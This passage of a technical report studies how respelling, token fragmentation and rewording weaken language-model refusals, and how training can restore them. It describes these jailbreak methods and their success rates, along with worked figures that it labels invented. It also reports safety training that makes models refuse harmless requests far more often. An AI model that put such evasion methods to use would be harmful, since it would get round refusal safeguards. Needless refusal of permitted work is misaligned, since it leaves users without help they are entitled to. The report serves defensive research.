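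| Sensitive words respelled | 122 | 61% | −35 points |
| Spelling restored | 190 | 95% | −1 point |
| Harmless words fragmented | 186 | 93% | −3 points |
| Reworded in ordinary words | 140 | 70% | −26 points |

Changing the tokens alone accounts for a drop of twelve points. Splitting harmless words into fragments causes a drop of only three points, so most of the twelve seem to depend on which words the tester re-tokenized.

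Respelling causes a 35-point drop, 23 points more than re-cutting, but the respelled words may also have been split into more tokens. With the invented merge table from the start of the report, gard/en has two tokens and "gadren" has five. If the tester re-cut words in the style of gard/en, the respelled requests were far more fragmented, and the extra 23 points could come from the spelling, the added fragmentation or both.

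To find out, the tester has to cut the correctly spelled word into as many tokens as its respelling. "Garden" can also be cut as g/a/r/d/en, the same five tokens that spell "gadren" in a different order. If refusal falls to 72 per cent when the tester re-cuts every sensitive word to match its respelling, fragmentation accounts for 24 of the 35 points and the spelling for 11. If refusal stays at 84 per cent, the spelling accounts for all 23 extra points. This division still assumes that the two effects add up, but fragmentation might do more damage to a word that is also misspelled.

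The 26 points lost to rewording need another explanation, since the words are whole and the tokens canonical. If the human readers think an assistant should refuse 98 per cent of the original requests but only 90 per cent of the reworded ones, some of the loss may be reasonable, because rewording made the requests less clearly harmful. That would still leave roughly 18 points attributable to the model.

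The size of each loss also affects what to repair. A service that accepts only text faces the full 26-point loss from rewording but not the 12-point loss from re-cutting. Changing the tokenizer is unlikely to recover the loss from rewording.

### How certain is a 12-point difference?

With 200 requests, chance alone moves a refusal rate by a point or two. If the original and re-cut versions came from two separate sets of requests, the standard error of the difference would be

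√(0.96 × 0.04/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 points. Twelve points is four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 18 points.

But the requests are the same in both versions, and the calculation ignores this. A paired test looks at each request and counts how often the model changed its mind. Let b be the number of requests that it refused originally and answered after re-cutting, and c the number that went the other way. The standard error is then

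√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 26 and c = 2, the difference is still 24 requests out of 200, or 12 points, and the standard error is only slightly smaller, at 2.5 points instead of 2.9.

Pairing helps more with small differences. Fragmenting the harmless words lowered refusal by 3 points, with an unpaired standard error of 2.3, so the drop might be due to chance. Suppose six requests went from refusal to answer and none went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, all six would change in the same direction only 3 per cent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶), which suggests a small but real effect. If ten had gone one way and four the other, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time.

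The pairs also show which refusals failed. Suppose that rewording turned 54 refusals into answers. If re-cutting and rewording caused failures independently, about 26 × 54/192, or 7, of the original refusals would fail in both tests. If 20 fail in both, the model probably refused those requests only weakly, and almost any change would have made it answer them. A developer would then do better to strengthen refusal on those requests than to look for a fault in particular tokens.

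When testers collect several replies to each version of a request, they should compare the versions' refusal rates request by request. Ten replies to each of 200 requests still make a sample of 200 requests, not 2,000 independent results, so collecting more replies can't make up for having too few requests.

### Which published designs isolate the tokenizer?

Few published experiments include more than two or three of these checks. This table sorts the main experiments by what differed between the runs being compared.

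| Comparison | What changed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Geh and colleagues: canonical and searched segmentations | Tokens | Tokens alone can weaken refusal; the search gives bad cases, not the average |
| GlitchPatch: requests before and after the repair | Tokens | Badly learned tokens cause some unsafe replies |
| Yang and colleagues: forged markers as identifiers or as text | Identifiers and sequence length | The effect of a reserved identifier, if length matters little |
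| Li and colleagues: safety words respelled | Spelling and tokens | The choice of words matters; the cause may be either change |
| Aswal and Jaiswal: mixed and phonetic prompts | Spelling, tokens and some language | The combined risk |
| Banerjee and colleagues: English and mixed prompts | Language and tokens | The combined risk |
| *TokenBreak*: classifiers with different tokenizers | Tokenizer and model family | Which of the tested classifiers held up |

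The experiments that isolate the tokenizer's effect mostly test attacks that need unusual access or unusual strings. Anyone can respell a request, but the evidence on respelling is confounded. None of the respelling studies in the table tested the same harmful requests with their original spelling but split into tokens as finely as respelling had split them. That experiment would be easy to run on any open-weight model.

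Comparing finished models introduces a further confound, because architecture, training and tokenizer all vary together. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) tested seven open models with four families of attack. Attacks that encoded the text worked best, at 64 to 67 per cent, and GPT-OSS-20B was the most robust model, with an average vulnerability of 18.5 per cent. The paper concludes that robustness depends mainly on architecture and training, not on the number of parameters. Seven models can show that size isn't the only factor, but this comparison, like *TokenBreak*'s comparison of classifiers, can't separate the tokenizer's effect from those of architecture and training. A model also has to decode encoded text before the text can do harm, so it may look safe because it failed to decode the attack.

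Swapping the tokenizer while keeping the model is a better design, and *TokenBreak* partly did this in its other experiment. This is harder with a chat model, because all of its training used one vocabulary. Some researchers have gone further and built models without a subword vocabulary.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads text as bytes, so it receives "gadren" and "garden" as the same six letters with two swapped, and no tokenizer splits the misspelled word into more pieces. If respelling weakens refusal mainly through the tokenizer, it should weaken refusal much less in a byte-level model with the same safety training. If refusal weakens just as much, the tokenizer is probably not at fault.

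A byte-level model is an imperfect control. Alqahtani and colleagues argue that reading bytes moves the design problem elsewhere instead of removing it, because the model now has to discover words and their parts on its own. Bytes also make sequences at least four times longer, so most recent byte-level models group them into larger units, usually called patches, before the main part of the model processes them. A misspelling can still change the patches, and how much depends on the model's design.

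The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, comes from Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*. A small language model first estimates how hard each byte is to predict, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the next byte is v. If eight letters are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If one letter has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, H is about 0.24. Whenever H rises above a threshold, BLT starts a new patch. In the name "George R.R. Martin", the G is hard to predict and so is the e after it. From there the rest is easy, so G is a patch by itself and everything from "e" onwards forms another. A light encoder turns each patch into one set of numbers, a large transformer processes the patches, and a light decoder converts the result back into bytes.

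However, for each byte, BLT also adds information about every sequence of three to eight bytes that ends there. The word "garden" contains the three-letter sequences gar, ard, rde and den, while "gadren" contains gad, adr, dre and ren, so the two words share none. A misspelling therefore disturbs much of what the encoder receives, even though the single letters match, and it probably moves some patch boundaries as well.

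H-Net learns its boundaries along with everything else. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, have an encoder produce a vector for each byte and then compare neighbouring vectors:

p = ½ (1 − cosine similarity).

A boundary goes wherever p is at least 0.5. If two neighbours have a similarity of 0.8, p is 0.1 and they stay in the same chunk. If their similarity is −0.2, p is 0.6 and a new chunk begins. Only the vectors at boundaries continue to the main network. Although no one specified where words end, the simplest version of the model put most boundaries at spaces. A version with two stages of grouping combined some words into phrases, such as "the backbone". It often still found the boundaries between words after the researchers removed the spaces.

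Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted an existing subword model, Olmo 3 7B, into a byte-level model with less than 1 per cent of a typical pretraining budget. They first trained a boundary predictor to copy the old tokenizer's boundaries, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy once it had access to the next byte. Bolmo also keeps the old subword embeddings and adds to each byte the embedding of the longest vocabulary entry that ends there. With the invented vocabulary, the last letter of "garden" would get the embedding of "den", but the last letter of "gadren" would get only that of "en". The misspelling therefore still changes which subword embeddings the model receives.

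Bolmo and Olmo 3 are attractive to testers because they are closely matched, but Bolmo keeps much of the tokenizer. H-Net removes more of it but was not converted from a subword model, so its developers had to train one for comparison.

### Do they cope better with damaged text?

The answer is yes for harmless tasks. Pagnoni and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. They damaged the text by dropping letters, repeating letters, randomising capitals, capitalising everything, or writing in capitals with spaces between the letters. The last column shows how much of its margin above guessing each model kept, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

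| Model | Clean text | Damaged text | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, 8B, 1 trillion tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% | 59% |
| BLT, 8B, same data | 80.6% | 65.1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, 16 trillion tokens | 80.7% | 64.3% | 71% |
| Token-based model, 1.3B | 58.0% | 32.3% | 22% |
| H-Net, two stages, 1.6B | 62.2% | 40.9% | 43% |

(The BLT paper prints 64.3 as BLT's average on damaged text, but its five separate scores average 65.1, which also fits the eight-point advantage that the text mentions.)

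BLT did better than a token-based model trained on the same data. Llama 3.1, a token-based model with sixteen times as much training, did nearly as well as BLT. More training can evidently give a token-based model much of the benefit that BLT gets from reading bytes. Comparing a byte-level model with a token-based one that had far more training would therefore hide the tokenizer's effect.

About four fifths of H-Net's average lead over the token-based model came from the two tests that changed capitals, where it led by 16.1 and 18.7 points. On text with dropped letters it led by 4.0 points, slightly less than its 4.2-point lead on clean text. On spaced-out capitals it did no better than the token-based model, and both were only six or seven points above guessing. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) also found an especially large gap for capitals, with the token-based model losing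 three times as much accuracy as a model that combines bytes into words. Capitals turn common words into unfamiliar tokens without making them much harder to read. A misspelling like "gadren" changes the spelling itself, so the headline scores probably overstate how much byte-level reading would help with respelled words.

Further training can make a byte-level model less robust to noise. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted token-based models into H-Nets in two stages, and robustness fell after the second stage, especially on text in spaced-out capitals. The paper suggests that the boundaries the model places in text had become fragile. Safety training could have the same effect, so testers should measure robustness again after it.

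Experiments on code come closest to separating the effects of surface damage from those of a change in structure. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model with 7 billion parameters solved fewer unchanged programming problems than a token-based one, but held up better when the researchers altered the problems. Most of the difference came from changes to spacing and indentation, which barely affected the byte-level model. Rewriting the code's syntax without changing what it did made every model perform much worse. If refusal behaves similarly, reading bytes could reduce the 35-point loss from respelling in the worked example but not the 26-point loss from rewording.

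A model that reads spelling better isn't necessarily safer, either. On one spelling task, BLT scored 99.9 per cent and the Llama 3 model trained on equal data scored 1.1 per cent. A model that handles letters this well should more easily recognise a disguised harmful word, but it should also more easily answer the disguised request. Which effect is stronger depends on whether its safety training carries over to the respelled word, and scores on harmless tasks don't measure that.

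### Bytes that don't make characters

Byte-level output can be invalid UTF-8, a fault that whole-word tokens don't have. For example, if a model writes only the first two of the euro sign's three bytes and then an ordinary letter, no program can decode the result properly, and the user sees a replacement symbol or an error.

Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, trained a model with 355 million parameters on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and tested it throughout training. Its ability to predict text stabilised after 2.1 billion tokens, but its ability to produce valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion. A developer who tracked only text prediction, the usual measure, would have concluded too soon that the model was ready. Given only the first byte of a four-byte character, the model completed all 43 test cases with the same emoji, the only four-byte character that had appeared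 in its training.

They then gave ten open models the opening bytes of characters and checked whether the output was strictly valid. The share of valid outputs ranged from 0.9 per cent for Gemma-3 1B to 89.8 per cent for Qwen-3.5 9B. The figures are low because the test is deliberately hard, and ordinary conversation rarely stops in the middle of a character. The models were subword models that fall back on bytes for rare characters, so the results don't show how often BLT, H-Net or Bolmo would produce invalid output.

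Moon and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use rare bytes to make a model produce output that evades a safety filter, but they didn't test this. A service can block invalid byte sequences by allowing only the bytes that UTF-8 permits at each step, although the model may still write the wrong character. Refusal tests need a separate category for replies that can't be decoded.

### The refusal test that is missing

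There appears to be no published refusal test on any byte-level model. For BLT and H-Net, the reason is that their developers evaluated them as pretrained models without safety training, and a model that has never learned to refuse can't show whether refusal survives a misspelling.

*A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (Aleph Alpha Research, 2026) describes models of up to 70 billion parameters that combine bytes into words, including versions converted from Llama 3.1. Post-training included safety examples and preference data filtered partly for safety, but the only benchmark listed under "Safety" is Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. Anyone can download the 8-billion-parameter version and compare its responses to harmful requests with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But Meta and Aleph Alpha used different safety data, so a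 difference in refusals could come from either the training or the tokenizer.

Bolmo offers a way to match the training better. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the weights of the base Olmo 3 from those of an instruction-trained version and added the difference to Bolmo. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 per cent, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3's 66.9 per cent. If the same method works for refusal, testers could give both models the same safety training with very little extra computation. They would first have to confirm that Bolmo refuses the original requests as often as Olmo 3 does, because the transfer changes only the main part of the model and doesn't always succeed.

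Suppose that both models refuse 96 per cent of the originals. After respelling, the token-based model refuses 61 per cent and the byte-level model 86 per cent. (These figures are invented too.) The losses are 35 and 10 points, so reading bytes saved 25:

(96 − 61) − (96 − 86) = 25 points.

With 200 requests and no pairing, the standard error of that figure is about 4.7 points, which covers only the choice of requests. Two models can also differ because of chance events in training, so the experiment needs several pairs of models before anyone can attribute the whole 25 points to how the models process text. The byte-level model's remaining 10 points would need an explanation that doesn't involve a subword tokenizer, unless the model, like Bolmo, still contains part of one.

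Some byte-level models allow a version of the re-cutting test. After training BLT, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered its entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which cut the same text into smaller patches and improved its scores but required more computation. A tester could do this to a BLT model with safety training and see whether it still refuses. If refusal dropped while the bytes stayed the same, the fault would lie in how the model groups text, and removing the tokenizer would not have fixed it. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) adds individual effects of subword tokenization to byte-level models to measure what each contributes to training. Measuring refusal in the same way could show which property of subword tokens weakens it.

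## Training refusal to hold under any segmentation and judging the result

Developers can train a model to refuse a harmful request however its words are split, without rebuilding much of the model, as replacing the subword tokenizer with bytes would require. When the text itself is unchanged, a service can undo an unusual segmentation by decoding the tokens and retokenizing the result, so this training matters most for misspelled requests and for open-weight models that people run themselves.

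A model can stop answering misspelled harmful requests just by refusing more requests of every kind, so developers can't judge the training by attack success alone.

### Varying how the training text is split

For the 2018 work on subword regularization, Kudo trained translation systems on randomly drawn splits of each sentence instead of always using the most probable one. The chance of drawing a split t is

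q(t) = p(t)^α / Σ p(s)^α,

where the sum covers all candidate splits s, and a smaller α makes the choice more even. In the earlier Unigram example, gard/en scored 0.00001 and gar/den 0.000004. If these were the only candidates, the system would draw gard/en 71 per cent of the time with α = 1 and 61 per cent with α = 0.5.

BPE doesn't assign probabilities to splits. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues proposed in 2020, produces different splits by skipping merges at random. With the invented merge table from the start of the report, a tokenizer that skips d + en every time will join gar and d instead, splitting "garden" into gard/en.

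*StochasTok* (2025) introduced a method that repeatedly picks a random token from the tokenizer's output and replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text. It runs after the tokenizer, so developers can use it with any tokenizer, and they can also add it to a pretrained model. Models that learned addition this way also handled number splits they hadn't seen in training.

The method only divides existing tokens, so it can't turn gar/den into gard/en. Steger and colleagues point out that it also misses some finer splits. For example, it can't cut "revolution" into re/vol/ution if the vocabulary contains neither "revol" nor "volution", because it would first have to produce one of them. Their alternative, Uniform-K, draws with equal probability from all segmentations at a chosen distance from the canonical one, including those that move a boundary.

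They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions about the letters in words and searched for segmentations that would make it give wrong answers. After fine-tuning on canonical text, the search cut accuracy from 94 to 6.1 per cent. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, accuracy under the same kind of search was 69.6 per cent, and the model did about as well as before on ordinary text.

Robustness seems to depend on when in training the segmentation is varied. Steger and colleagues also pretrained a tiny 50-million-parameter model on varied segmentations. It was only mildly robust after they fine-tuned it on canonically segmented text, and varying the segmentation during fine-tuning as well helped much more. Geh and colleagues suggested building safety into pretraining, but if larger models behave like this one, developers would also need to vary the segmentation during safety training.

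For a request x with the desired reply y, such training would lower the average of

−log π(y | t), with t drawn at random from T(x).

The reply y would be a refusal for a harmful request and a normal answer for a harmless one. Applying this training to refusals is still an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only question answering. A question about letters has the same correct answer however the tokenizer splits it, so the model could learn to ignore the segmentation. In safety training, the model would learn this only if developers varied the segmentation of harmless requests as much as that of harmful ones. Otherwise it could learn to refuse requests because their tokens are unusual.

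### Adding fragmented requests to safety training

Li and colleagues found no deliberately fragmented prompts in 30,000 public safety-training examples, then tried training models on such prompts. They compared 68 experimental conditions, using 55 trained checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families.

Some of the training was supervised fine-tuning. The rest was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which uses two replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it lowers

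−log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]),

where π₀ is the model before training, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket starts at 0. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the bracket rises to log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls.

DPO didn't work reliably. In the three model families where Li and colleagues could rule out training pool size as an explanation, no DPO setting kept attack success low across different prompt pools and random seeds.

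Supervised fine-tuning closed the gap in three of the five families, but the models also refused harmless prompts more often. If nearly all the fragmented prompts in training were harmful, the models may have learned to refuse almost everything, or to refuse any fragmented text, just as a model can learn to refuse any request containing "kill".

These results apply to one inexpensive form of training, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

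W′ = W + BA.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. A correction of that size might be enough to make the model refuse more often in general, but not to teach it to separate harmful from harmless fragmented text. Adjusting all the weights might work better, or it might cause the same collapse. LoRA can teach some robustness to segmentation, since Steger and colleagues also used it to fine-tune their Llama model.

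### Telling a selective repair from general refusal

To distinguish the two outcomes, Li and colleagues introduced Conv-Benign, which they describe as a candidate paired diagnostic. A paired test matches each harmful request with a harmless one that has similar wording and the same kind of fragmentation, so the main difference is what the user wants. A selectively repaired model refuses only the harmful request, while a model that has become generally reluctant refuses both.

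A tester can summarise the result as

separation = harmful requests refused (%) − harmless requests refused (%).

Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones, a separation of 55 points. A repair that raises these rates to 95 and 8 per cent increases the separation to 87 points. Another that raises them to 98 and 75 per cent reduces the separation to 23 points, even though fewer attacks succeed.

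Training against ordinary jailbreaks has produced something close to the bad case. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) identified the prompts that two small Llama models most often answered harmfully and trained each model on its own safe replies to them. Attack success fell from 11.5 per cent for one model and 20.1 per cent for the other to between 1 and 3 per cent. But refusal of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22 per cent to 74–94 per cent. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, the separation between refusal rates for attacks and for these harmless prompts was at least 58 percentage points before training and at most 25 afterwards.

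### Training the model to answer both versions alike

Consistency training takes the correct reply from the model itself. In the version called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers an ordinary request, and developers save its reply y. They then train it to give the same reply to altered versions of the request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

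−Σ log π(y | x), for every altered version x.

This suits segmentation well in principle, because the saved reply is a refusal for harmful requests and an answer for harmless ones, so the same procedure can teach both.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal values, rather than its replies, to match across two prompts. ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Fragmenting a word changes its tokens, so this form of ACT could compare only the text after the last altered word. BCT avoids this limitation because it doesn't need to match up the two prompts' tokens.

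The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models on requests that each model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. These are the results for Gemini. The separation in the last column is only a rough guide because the harmful requests come from the ClearHarm set and the harmless ones from WildJailbreak, so they aren't matched pairs.

| Training | Harmful answered | Harmless answered | Separation |
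|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 98.1% | 30.3 |
| ACT | 52.2% | 95.2% | 43.0 |
| DPO | 3.5% | 63.8% | 60.3 |
| BCT | 2.9% | 73.1% | 70.2 |
| Imitating an older model's replies | 11.2% | 87.5% | 76.3 |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model should refuse, and they expect that adding harmless prompts would reduce the problem. They also say that some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less too. Training on replies from an older Gemini model gave a higher separation than training on the model's own replies, so the model's own replies weren't clearly the best targets.

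DPO did far better against these jailbreaks than against fragmentation, but the jailbreaks mostly added text around a request and left its words intact. The results show that consistency training can restore refusal, but leave open whether it would do so when the sensitive words are hard to recognise.

BCT also does not always work on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues used it to reduce ClearHarm attack success on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4 to 11.0 per cent. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used it on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and attack success was 49 per cent without BCT and 51 per cent with it. They used LoRA, whereas Irpan's team adjusted the attention weights directly. The tests also differed, as the different success rates without BCT show, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

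Consistency training for another purpose can make refusal worse. When Gautam and colleagues trained the model to stay calm after a user repeatedly rejected its answers, jailbreak success rose from 49 to 87 per cent. They suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that consistency training suppresses some faults and amplifies others, especially sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. It advises developers to repeat adversarial tests after training. They should also check the saved replies beforehand, because if a model answers a normally spelled harmful request, consistency training will teach it to answer the misspelled versions too.

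### Restoring refusal in the late layers

Aswal and Jaiswal applied a similar idea directly to respelled words. Because their English probes had become less accurate on phonetic prompts after layer 17 of Llama-3-8B, they froze layers 0 to 17 and trained layers 18 to 32, using the model's own response to the English prompt as the target. The training needed no refusal labels. Its loss had two parts:

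L = α L_align + β L_distill, with α = β = 1.

The alignment term makes the internal values for the two prompts point in the same direction:

L_align = average over the trained layers of [1 − cos(h_English, h_phonetic)].

Each h is an average over all the tokens in a prompt, so the two prompts can have different numbers of tokens. The distillation term makes the probabilities of the next token match:

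L_distill = τ² Σ p_English log(p_English / p_phonetic).

Setting τ = 2 flattens both sets of probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. Leaving τ aside, suppose the model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 after the English prompt and 0.2 after the phonetic one, and otherwise begins an answer. The sum is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. The sum is 0 when the model is equally likely to refuse both prompts.

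The test used 521 harmful requests that fine-tuned models had automatically converted into the phonetic style.

| Training | Attack success | Relevance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Alignment only | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Distillation only | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Distillation produced nearly all of the improvement. Alignment alone hardly improved safety and made most answers irrelevant, although adding it to distillation kept slightly more answers on topic. The best version still gave harmful answers to about one request in five.

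The relevance rate covers only harmful prompts, so a model that refused every harmless phonetic prompt could still score 0.91. Aswal and Jaiswal don't report how often the repaired model refuses harmless prompts, though they had produced 460 harmless prompts in the same phonetic style for other experiments.

They tested the repair on one model and one mixture of languages, Hindi and English, and leave other languages to future work. The frozen layers probably limit how well the repair generalises. If those layers fail to recover a word from an unfamiliar spelling, the later layers have nothing to connect with refusal. The repair is more likely to work on new spellings and languages that the model already reads well, so testers can first check the model's understanding with comprehension questions. Testers could then try the repair on misspelled English without Hindi, and on German mixed with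 English, where Banerjee and colleagues found some of the highest attack success rates. Including harmless messages in each style would show whether the model had learned to recognise harm or only to refuse messages written in that style.

### What a repaired model should pass

Developers should set limits for every test before training begins and accept the model only if it meets them all. In this invented example, each of the first four rows uses 200 requests.

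| Test | Limit | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answered, kind of fragmentation used in training | at most 10% | 40% | 3% | Pass |
| Harmful answered, new kind of fragmentation | at most 15% | 42% | 9% | Pass |
| Matched harmless refused, kind used in training | at most 10% | 6% | 71% | Fail |
| Harmless refused, ordinary spelling | at most 5% | 3% | 18% | Fail |
| General knowledge, correct answers | at least 69% | 70% | 70% | Pass |

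The training greatly reduced attack success, but it also made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Assuming the model refused every harmful request that it didn't answer, the gap between its refusal rates on harmful requests and on the matched harmless ones fell from 60 − 6 = 54 points to 97 − 71 = 26. The knowledge test doesn't detect this change because its questions look nothing like requests that a model might refuse.

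Sampling error also matters when a measured rate is close to a limit. With 200 requests, a measured rate of 9 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of about 4 points, so we can conclude that the true rate is below 15 per cent but not that it is below 10. Margins can be wider in practice. Irpan and colleagues had 105 harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and the interval around BCT's 73.1 per cent runs from 64.4 to 81.7.

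Testing on new requests doesn't show whether refusal holds under new kinds of fragmentation. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others, but the jailbreaks had the same format in both sets. Developers should leave whole categories of fragmentation out of training. If they train on swapped letters, they can test on phonetic spellings, spaces inside words and re-cut tokens, and report each category separately. The keyboard-layout example from HiveTraceGuard-Pro, where training and test differed in only six letters, shows how narrow the learned protection can be.

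At least one test should search for harmful segmentations using the finished model, because a random sample alone can make the training look much more effective than it is. In experiments by Steger and colleagues, models trained with Uniform-K lost less than 5 points of accuracy on random segmentations but about 25 points on harmful ones found by search.

Measuring whether training reduces ordinary capability requires comparing the model with itself before training. Irpan and colleagues report that Gemini scored 85.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after BCT against jailbreaks. The untrained model scored 90.3 per cent in their sycophancy experiments. If both runs used the same version of the test, the training lowered the score by about five points. Comparing only the trained models would have hidden this drop. The two Gemma 3 models had no such drop.

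Testing several seeds is necessary because a good result from one may be luck. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that identically trained models fail on different attacks. Passing the tests with one seed is therefore a reason to approve that checkpoint, but not to trust the training recipe. Developers who retrain with the same recipe have to run every test again, including those for attacks that the previous checkpoint resisted.

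Whether a model meets the limits also depends on who grades the replies. Li and colleagues found that the choice of judge shifted results by up to 18 points, enough to turn a pass at 8 per cent into a fail at 26. Developers can require a pass from every judge, or measure the improvement over the untrained model with each one. Judging replies to harmless requests may need more care than judging replies to attacks. On deliberately difficult examples, Irpan and colleagues agreed with their automated judge 91 per cent of the time about unsafe replies, but only 79 per cent about whether the model had refused a harmless request.
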